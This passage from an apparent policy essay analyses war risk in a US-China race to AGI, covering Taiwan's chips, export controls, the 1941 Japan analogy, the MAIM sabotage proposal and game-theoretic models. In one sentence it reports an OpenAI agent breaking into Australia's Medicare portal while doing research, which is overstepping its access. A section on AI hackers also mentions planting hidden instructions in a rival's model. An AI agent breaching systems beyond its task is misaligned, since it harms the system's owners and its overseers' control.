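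Taiwan also makes most of the chips that the AI race depends on. A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processor chips in 2019, with the rest in South Korea. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) accounts for nearly all of Taiwan's capacity. TSMC has since begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, but it still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan.

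### Whether cutting off the chips would help the country behind

American export controls have given China less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC can't make the best AI chips for Chinese companies. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, in return for a share of the revenue.

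A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, without having to import them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to these rented chips entirely.

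China could not solve this problem by capturing TSMC's factories, because the factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan, American software and constant help from engineers abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

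A blockade could still slow the United States down. Suppose American laboratories start with 10 units of computing power and add 5 a year, 4 of them from Taiwan. Chinese laboratories start with 2 units and add 1 a year from their own factories. The American advantage stays at five to one while supplies continue. If chips from Taiwan stop, that advantage falls to three to one after two years (12 units against 4) and about two to one after five (15 against 7).

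The numbers are invented, but the delay is realistic because chips already in data centres would keep working. Cutting off supplies would therefore do little to stop a rival that was a year from a decisive breakthrough. It would be more useful in a slow race, but the United States would then have time to expand production elsewhere. The example leaves out the damage to China's own economy and the chance that a blockade leads to war. A Chinese government that understood all this would be unlikely to blockade Taiwan over AI alone. But if it was already inclined to act for political reasons, it might see the harm to American AI as an added benefit.

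For Pruet and colleagues, whether computing power will become a decisive national resource is one of the main uncertainties about AI, partly because the answer affects motives for preemption. If leaders came to see chips as such a resource, each new restriction on them would look less like a trade dispute and more like an attempt to weaken their country permanently.

### The comparison with Japan in 1941

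Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the standard warning about such restrictions. Japan bought roughly 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off supplies. Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, or less if it fought a major war.

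The navy's leaders argued that waiting would only weaken them. The United States was also building a huge fleet, and Japanese planners expected their own navy's strength to fall from about 70 per cent of America's in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. To get the oil back through diplomacy, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its advance on the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. Mueller cites Japan as a case of strategic desperation and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

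China's position is less desperate than Japan's was in 1941. Ships burn oil every day, whereas a country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones. China also makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and has known about the restrictions for years. Japan could capture oilfields and use them, while an invasion of Taiwan would probably wreck the chip factories. Japan also did not face an enemy with nuclear weapons.

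The comparison holds better for what the losing country expects than for the chips themselves. Japan's leaders faced a worsening shortage and a military balance that was shifting against them, and they saw no acceptable deal. Export controls could have the same effect if China's leaders believed that AGI was close, that they would lose the race for lack of chips, and that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. So far China has responded by investing in its own industry, restricting exports of rare earth metals and negotiating, which suggests that its government thinks it has time.

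### How dependence on Taiwan restrains both sides

Many analysts think Taiwan's chip factories make war less likely, an idea the journalist Craig Addison popularised as the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. A war would deprive China of chips that its electronics industry needs, and the United States of most of its supply of AI processors. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut output in the first year by nearly 17 per cent in China and nearly 7 per cent in the United States. It estimated that a blockade would cut output by about 9 per cent in China and about 3 per cent in the United States.

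In the threshold example, suppose losing the chips adds 10 to the cost of a war for the country behind, whoever starts it. Striking first would then cost that country 60, and being struck first would cost it 110. If waiting still cost it 20, it would strike only if q exceeded 0.44, instead of 0.375. This restores about half of the stability that the AI race took away.

Taiwan's silicon shield did not exist during earlier crises over the island, including one in 1958 when American commanders discussed using nuclear weapons against China. None of those crises led to war between the two countries. They also show that the dispute does not depend on chips. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders may accept large economic losses to stop the island from declaring independence. Heavy trade among European countries did not prevent war in 1914.

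The two countries' policies are also weakening the shield. Export controls deny China Taiwan's best chips, so China would lose less in a war. New factories in Arizona reduce what the United States would lose, although they will take years to replace Taiwan's. If AGI arrived in 2028, the United States would still depend heavily on Taiwan and would have strong reasons both to defend it and to avoid a war there. By 2035 it might depend on Taiwan much less. A quick transition would therefore come while the shield was stronger, but it would leave less time to make nuclear forces safe against the fears that a crisis can set off.

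## Attacks on a rival's AI projects, from sabotage to air strikes

A government that fears a rival's AI could attack the AI project itself rather than Taiwan or the rival's missiles. It could steal the project's secrets, corrupt its software, cut off its power or bomb its data centres. Governments already spy on and hack each other constantly without going to war, so the milder of these attacks would be nothing new. The exposure argument depends on how far a frightened government would go and whether its rival would escalate in response.

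### When leaders would think an attack worthwhile

In the most direct assessment, a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash set technical forecasts aside and ask what leaders would do if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as a series of excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

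By this logic, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever builds it first to keep both. The danger is smaller if factories and armed forces take years to adopt new AI systems, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and estimate that the risk of war is low, because leaders would have to believe several things at once. They would have to believe that the shift in power was decisive and irreversible, that it would put them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without setting off a general war that destroyed them anyway. Then, the two researchers write, "they might roll the iron dice".

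The beliefs about AI on that list tend to occur together. A president who becomes convinced that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow will probably also expect the shift to be large, quick and permanent. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant seems crazy. The low estimate therefore depends mainly on the beliefs about force, since a leader who holds all the beliefs about AI can still doubt that bombing would stop it.

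The finding that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's seems odd at first. A rival's monopoly might leave the country at the rival's mercy, while losing its own would only mean living with an equal. If fear were the only motive, the country should be more likely to attack to prevent the rival's monopoly.

The other variables probably explain the result. A country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, whereas a country without it would be risking war over a forecast. The holder could also use its AGI to find and disrupt the rival's project, and perhaps to limit the damage from retaliation. The country behind has the better reason to attack, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent with weaker tools.

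The danger of war could continue even if the United States built AGI first. If the present gap between American and Chinese models held, an American monopoly on AGI would last only months, and a president would have only those months to decide whether to use force to extend it.

Specialists disagree widely on how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end, and at the low end *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Burdette, Karl Mueller and two others.

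### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states will attack threatening AI projects, and they hope the prospect of attack will keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from making one.

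A state racing to build advanced AI threatens its rivals whatever its intentions, which gives them a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, quotes the reasoning that if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.

The attacks form a ladder that starts with spying, through which a government learns how far its rival has got. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that fails, the attacker can move to open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, and then to physical strikes. The top rung is threatening targets unrelated to AI. A reader's comment on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the proposal on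 the forum LessWrong, praised its candour about missile strikes. The passage the reader quoted also calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary", because the lower rungs should be enough.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that matters for the risk of war. A nuclear state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it doesn't have to act unless it is attacked. Under MAIM, a threatened state has to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, and may have to act against a rival that has attacked nobody. Mazarr calls this a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction. Late action is also less likely to work under MAIM. A submarine can still retaliate a week after a nuclear war begins, but sabotage a week after a rival completes a superintelligence may be useless.

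Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need safeguards. They want states to tell each other in advance which steps they would take and in what order, so that a rival does not mistake sabotage of a data centre for the start of a wider war. They want AI data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people. They also want each side to be able to see some of what happens inside the other's data centres, so that neither attacks on suspicion alone.

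These conditions depend on each country leaving its own AI projects open to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that an American who wanted MAIM to work would not want the country's AI companies to reach the highest level of security, because China could then neither see what they were doing nor stop it by hacking, and might turn to missiles. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, want data centres dispersed, hardened and duplicated, so that no single attack could do enough damage to be worth trying. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of threats.

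Either recommendation could work once fully adopted, but the dangerous period is the transition from one to the other. If American companies began moving their computers underground, China could conclude that it was about to lose its chance to interfere. This would be the commitment problem on a smaller scale.

### Seeing the danger in time

Critics answered the proposal within weeks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025), and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then gathered the best arguments from both sides.

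One objection is that a rival can't see AI progress well enough to know when to act. Satellites can detect missile silos but not algorithms, and laboratories keep their strongest models private. Defenders of MAIM reply that spies can get this information. Delaney doubts that American companies could hide their technical progress from Chinese intelligence, and expects even a rapid takeoff to last months or years, long enough for Beijing to notice. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might escape notice, but progress has been steady so far.

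Chinese leaders would have to judge what an American AI system could do to them, which is harder than finding out what has been built and can't be learned from stolen files. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could watch the American programme closely and still conclude that it would not produce superintelligence.

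Mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one would be worse. Suppose Chinese intelligence would raise the alarm nine times in ten if an American laboratory were close to superintelligence, and one time in ten if it were not. If the chance that a laboratory is that close in a given year is 5 per cent, only about a third of alarms will be correct (0.045 ÷ 0.14). If the chance is 30 per cent, nearly four in five will be. The agency is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely people thought a breakthrough was beforehand. Attacks based on such alarms would mostly hit harmless projects in years when few people expect a breakthrough, and leaders would find the alarms most convincing when everyone thinks the race is nearly over.

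### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a threatened state would have to decide which development in a rival's AI program should trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a nuclear explosion either happens or it doesn't. The usual candidate for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but this happens by degrees. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If that counts as crossing the line, the leading laboratories have already crossed it without being bombed.

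A racing state can take advantage of this. Delaney describes "salami-slicing", in which the United States adds computing power and lengthens its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step is worth starting a war over.

One reply is that a vague line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it behaves more cautiously than it would if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. The other reply is that the attacks themselves can show where the line is. China would begin with hacking and small acts of sabotage rather than missiles, and the United States could recognize the warning and negotiate.

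The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. Both sides can see the aircraft on radar and know where the border runs, and the loss of one jet is bearable. With AI, the two governments may disagree about whether anything has happened. The second reply also works only if the victim notices the sabotage and recognises it as a warning. Bugs can also make training runs fail, so the victim may mistake sabotage for a bug and miss the warning.

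### How much a delay is worth

Critics also object that sabotage only delays a project. Engineers can restart a ruined training run from a saved copy or rebuild a data centre, and they will guard their work better afterwards. Delaney adds that the United States might move the work underground or spread it over many sites so that it could continue under attack.

The worked example from the theory of preventive war helps show what a delay would be worth. In that example, the disputed prize yielded 1 unit a year and was worth 20 to a state that kept it for good, and a nuclear war meant a loss of 100. Suppose the threatened state keeps the whole prize for as long as it can delay its rival, then loses it. Ignoring other losses from the attack, the gain from the delay divided by 100 is the highest risk of nuclear war worth running.

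| What the attack achieves | Gain to the attacker | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' delay | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Five years' delay | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| A 30-point better chance of keeping the prize for good | 6 | 6% |
| Certainty of keeping the prize for good | 20 | 20% |

A computer virus that set the rival back six months might well carry less than a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war, but a missile strike on the rival's territory would surely carry a higher risk than that. If an attack can achieve only a short delay, a sensible government limits itself to less escalatory attacks, such as sabotage.

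The third row is the most worrying because a short delay could decide who finishes first. Suppose the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 32. An attack that delays the American project by six months cuts its lead from eight months to two, and a second such attack puts China ahead. Either side might take large risks to finish first, particularly near the end of the race.

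The United States would presumably do the same to China. If each side set the other back by a year, the Americans would finish after 36 months and the Chinese after 44. The order would be unchanged, and the world would spend an extra year exposed to every other danger while two nuclear powers attacked each other's computers. An advocate of speed who expected racing to save two years would lose one of them. MAIM's supporters regard such a slowdown as a benefit because it allows more time to make AI safe, but someone who wants speed in order to shorten the exposure to nuclear war can't count it as one.

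It is uncertain whether sabotage could delay a rival by six months. Delaney points out that the computers for training frontier models sit in a few large sites that are fairly easy to damage, and that hardening them would be expensive and take years. An attacker might also plant hidden instructions in a rival's model, or claim to have done so. The owner could then never be sure that the model was safe to use in a weapon, even if it passed every test. This kind of sabotage would mainly undermine the technology's military value, which a decisive strategic advantage depends on, rather than delay its development.

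### What AI hackers change

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyberattacks between states have nearly always been tactical, despite decades of predictions that they would decide wars. Attackers could not predict the effects of their operations, secrecy rules hindered planning, and no government had enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

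AI has weakened the last of these obstacles, because agents can now do some of the experts' work. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending at the time.

A frontier laboratory's training systems are probably much better defended than a statistics portal. After breaking in, an attacker would also have to understand a training run well enough to do lasting harm undetected, so Sulmeyer's point about unpredictable effects applies here too. Still, a shortage of skilled hackers is now a weaker reason to doubt that states could carry out the sabotage MAIM relies on.

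The change helps the United States more than China, because American companies own the best hacking models and can also use them to find and close the holes in their own systems. MAIM is supposed to be mutual, but the weaker country's threat may fade as the gap in AI grows, just when that country has most to fear. China might be able to hack into an American laboratory today but not in two years.

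A Chinese government that foresaw this would have a reason to act early, or to plant hidden access in American systems while it still could. The United States would have trouble telling whether China meant to use that access soon or only as a last resort. If China gave up on hacking, its remaining options for escalation would all be physical.

### Whether sabotage would stay limited

The record of covert sabotage, the least escalatory kind of attack, is fairly reassuring. The Stuxnet attack on Iran did not start a war, and Iran appears to have responded with cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company. Both sides could deny responsibility. But Stuxnet hit a weaker state's nuclear programme and destroyed machines that mattered little to the rest of Iran's economy.

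Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. A single data centre might train a model, run hospital software and serve the armed forces. American leaders who found their AI systems failing would have to judge whether China wanted to slow a research project or to blind them before a war.

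Beyond cyberattack, China has fewer conventional options than the United States for striking its rival's data centres. American aircraft and submarines could hit a data centre in China with conventional missiles. China has little besides its intercontinental missiles that could reach most of the American mainland, and those were built to carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon has reported that China may be working on conventional versions, but the United States could not tell from radar which kind was coming. A Chinese strike meant to destroy one building would therefore look like the start of a nuclear war until the missile landed.

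China might instead hire criminals to cut cables and damage power connections, which Delaney ranks just above cyberattack. Delaney's escalation ladder continues past conventional missiles to nuclear weapons, including high-altitude explosions that would wreck electronics across the country. Each step is much less likely than the one below it, but an attacker with few conventional options would quickly run out of steps that anyone could call limited.

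Threats might prevent attacks from getting that far, but only if the other side believed them. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, and Delaney thinks Washington could mistake a real one for a bluff. Escalating slowly would help show that China was serious, but it would also give American leaders time to commit publicly to not giving in. A president might prefer a negotiated slowdown but still be afraid of looking weak.

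There is reason to expect the United States to back down. Delaney argues that dominating the world through AI is not a high priority for the American public, but that avoiding nuclear war would be if people thought such a war was likely. China could make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit its own AI work in return. But if China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own, the United States would almost certainly retaliate.

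### One attempt to put numbers on it

Delaney, one of the few people in this debate to give probabilities, estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Given that fear, Delaney estimates about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months and, given such attacks, about a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly a 25 per cent chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts.

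The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, though Delaney does not calculate this. The chance of an effective attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and the United States does not back down in 40 per cent of those cases.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
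| China expects it, but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The last row includes confrontations in which the United States repairs the damage and carries on, or only hacks China in return, so it is not a forecast of nuclear war. If one in ten of those confrontations became a nuclear war, the risk would be 1.7 per cent, and if one in three did, it would be nearly 6 per cent, but nobody has good evidence for either fraction.

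The three estimates are one person's judgement, and they are probably not as independent as the multiplication assumes. Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard, which would lower the figure in the last row. But if China were frightened enough to attack, the United States might want superintelligence badly enough to fight for it. The figures are also in tension with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because a hacking campaign could delay American AI by six months without anyone calling it a war.

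The model includes only two countries, but Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has no hope of winning the race itself. China can still believe that it will catch up, perhaps by stealing the finished AI model. A country that can't compete gains by slowing everyone down, and an American promise to share the lead with China wouldn't reassure it.

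### The trap in the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman use the risk of such attacks to argue against racing at all. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence is that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true, China's leaders can work it out too, and they have strong reason to stop the United States before it wins, by sabotage or by bombing its data centres. If it is false, China has much less to fear, but the United States also has much less to gain by hurrying.

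The argument is strongest against people who say openly that the winner will dominate the world, because saying so gives their rival a motive to attack. It is weaker against anyone who wants to build AI quickly for other reasons, such as curing diseases. It also assumes that the two governments share the same beliefs about AI. If an American president were convinced that superintelligence was near but China's leaders dismissed the idea as marketing, the United States could race without provoking an attack, at least until China's leaders changed their minds. Even a government with a reason to intervene may be unable to do so.

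Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that rivals would act against a bid for dominance. They want to organise rivals' threats into a stable deterrent, while Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody gave rivals a reason to make threats. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance as a solution. Patell and Guest quote them as writing that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (artificial superintelligence), and object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

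Rendall and colleagues worry about such attacks but also give reasons to doubt that they would happen. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that does not believe in superintelligence will not go to war over it, though that complacency is dangerous in other ways. It may also be impossible to eliminate a rival's programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and the two countries with data centres worth bombing have nuclear weapons.

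They worry about what happens when the disbelief ends. They think a government would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it were evident that the other side's leading AIs were going through an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Scepticism therefore helps keep the peace early in a race, but it could vanish within weeks near the end. A fast race makes this worse, because leaders who had given the subject no thought would have to learn about it, decide whether to believe it and choose a response almost at once.

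*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and by what means, it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Press coverage focused on strikes against Chinese data centres, but the recommendation is for an exercise, and "intervene" could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage or force. Stokes also advises the government to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, which assumes that the United States could lose the race and survive.

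The rest of the report gives little support for an attack. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth and military power and might not always succeed. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Stokes wants the United States to discuss AGI in its talks with China, and wants better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

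CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The choices and the case for intervention would differ in each phase. But the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, so a government that planned to act in the second phase could already be in the third. At an online event a week after the report came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start determining what intelligence they would need to justify intervention.

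## What game models and war games of the race find

The exercise CNAS recommends has precedents. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have modelled the race as a mathematical game, and others have asked people to play the governments and companies involved. Most of the models leave war out or treat it as one of several harms, so their results depend heavily on which actions the modellers allow a frightened country to take.

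### Two countries that choose how fast to go

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single decision by two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some safety work. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

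If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c when AGI arrives, no matter who built it. The term c covers every danger of haste, including loss of control, new weapons and instability between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The result depends on whether this gain is larger than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 20:

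| Choices | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 30, neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, which gives it 30 instead of 10, so a higher c makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

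War enters this model only as part of the cost c, and neither country can attack the other. The cost also applies only when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive attack would come earlier. A greater danger of war therefore makes both countries more cautious in the model, although in real life it might lead one of them to strike.

The basic game is also a poor test of the exposure argument. It gives no reward for reaching AGI sooner, since the prize is the same at any date and no other dangers build up in the meantime. And it assumes that haste adds danger, which is the point in dispute.

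In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If c is 10 and both paces earn the same along the way, the threat works only while AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next round. A country that breaks the deal gains its 20 only if AGI arrives before the other can respond, but it incurs the cost of 10 whenever AGI arrives. Restraint that holds for years could therefore collapse once AGI is likely to arrive in the next round. Restraint also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so strongly.

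### When sabotage is one of the choices

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version of the model, each country chooses once between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it.

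Suppose each country's economy grows by 3 per cent a year if they cooperate and 1 per cent if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it grows by 4 per cent and its victim does not grow at all. Each country then grows faster by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This result depends on a saboteur gaining more from its rival's setback than it loses by giving up cooperation. If sabotaging a cooperative rival brought growth of only 2 per cent, perhaps because trade collapsed, mutual cooperation would be stable.

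In Root's one-shot game, both countries carry out sabotage, which conflicts with the hope of Hendrycks and colleagues that states under MAIM will rarely have to act on the threat. But MAIM depends on states making sabotage conditional on what their rivals do, and players who choose only once cannot do this.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model and in much of game theory. The likely reason is that repetition helps only if a cheated country can retaliate later, and a weapon or first strike that cripples the victim would prevent that.

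Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others. These dangers have much the same effect as a large c.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger, however large, may fail to restrain anyone. In the model, two countries each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it collects a prize V, less any share that goes to its rival. Otherwise the system causes a disaster and each country loses D.

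If the rival's share is zero, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the country that comes second expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so deploying first is better whenever the prize V is larger than I ÷ π.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. The attacker's payoff has the same form, but π is now the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. A country that waits keeps the peace and loses nothing. Striking first therefore pays only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, which rises with D. If I is 10 and π is 0.5, the two thresholds are:

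| Loss from disaster or retaliation (D) | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |

The middle column also gives the prize above which deploying AGI would be worthwhile in its own right, once a country counts its own expected loss from disaster. If D is 100 and the prize is between 20 and 120, a country deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows. A version for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AGI to a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, which no company in a normal market would build.

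The two columns differ because of what Tan assumes will happen to a country that waits. In the nuclear standoff nobody attacks it, but in the AGI race its rival deploys anyway, so waiting offers no protection. The horror of nuclear war would also fail to restrain a country certain that its rival was about to launch. If waiting meant that nobody deployed AGI, the last column would match the middle one.

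With D at 100 and a prize of 60, for instance, deploying first is worth −30, deploying second is worth −50, and a world in which nobody deploys is worth 0. A country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and should race if it expects its rival to race. Both restraint and racing are therefore stable, as in the right-hand column of the first table. Tan shows why a race is hard to stop once both countries expect it, but not that they must race.

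Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already under way, in which each side treats the other's acceleration as given. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could change the calculation. A leader who knew the rival was years from being able to deploy could safely wait for the higher threshold. But monitoring might also show the trailing country that it was about to lose, and push it to release an unsafe system first.

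A larger potential disaster can even speed up the race if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent. With D at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which covers the cost of deployment. The threshold falls from 20 to zero, so the country would deploy first even if there were no prize.

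### Whether a rival could retaliate against the country that deploys

Tan's model of the AGI race omits retaliation on the assumption that a safe AGI would give its owner complete dominance. The evidence on submarines, mobile missiles and command links casts doubt on that assumption. If the loser could still retaliate, the outcome would depend on which side was harmed.

A penalty that falls only on the country that deploys would restore deterrence. Tan shows this for a developer that forfeits money, but a rival's attack on the winner's data centres could have a similar effect. If such an attack were certain and reduced the winner's payoff by 30, the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile would rise from 20 to 80. With a prize of 60 and D at 100, deploying first would be worth −60 and coming second −50, so neither country would want to go first.

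Suppose that deployment by either country always led to a nuclear war that lowered each country's payoff by another 100. Deploying first would then be worth −130 and coming second −150. The difference is still 20, so a country convinced that its rival will deploy would prefer to go first. But if it thinks its rival might wait, the prospect of war gives it a much stronger reason to wait too, since it would get 0 if both waited and −130 if it deployed. The threat of war must also be believable, so a government that had already lost the race would have to prefer nuclear war to living under a dominant rival.

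A secure deterrent could help by making defeat more bearable. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep its independence and 40 per cent of the benefits, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 20 to 100. At an equal split, no prize is large enough. The threshold still doesn't depend on D, but the race is much easier to resist when the winner gains only a modest advantage.

### The jackpot objection to MAIM

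Some critics of MAIM think the prize is so large that no threat of sabotage could deter a country from pursuing it. A nuclear attacker expects almost certain ruin, while a country that races to superintelligence under MAIM risks a damaged project and lost time, with a chance of nearly unlimited wealth and power if the sabotage fails. The critics model this prize as a jackpot of infinite value. Racing is then always better than restraint, and attacking a rival begins to look better than trusting it.

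That argument depends mainly on treating the prize as infinite. Any chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss, but a slow and careful project might win the same prize, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the reckless one.

The objection also holds with ordinary numbers. Suppose a project's owner loses 20 if it is sabotaged, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Racing is worthwhile if the prize is above 180, because a 10 per cent chance of winning then outweighs a 90 per cent chance of losing 20. If sabotage works 99 times in 100, the prize has to be above 1,980. If it never fails, no prize is large enough. MAIM therefore needs very reliable sabotage when leaders expect a very large prize, and sabotage that only delays a project would rarely meet that standard.

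The countries' choices also depend on what the loser can expect. A rival has little reason to attack if the benefits of superintelligence would spread to everyone. But if the loser expects to be at the winner's mercy, both countries will take large risks, one to win the race and the other to stop it from winning.

### How players behaved when they were losing

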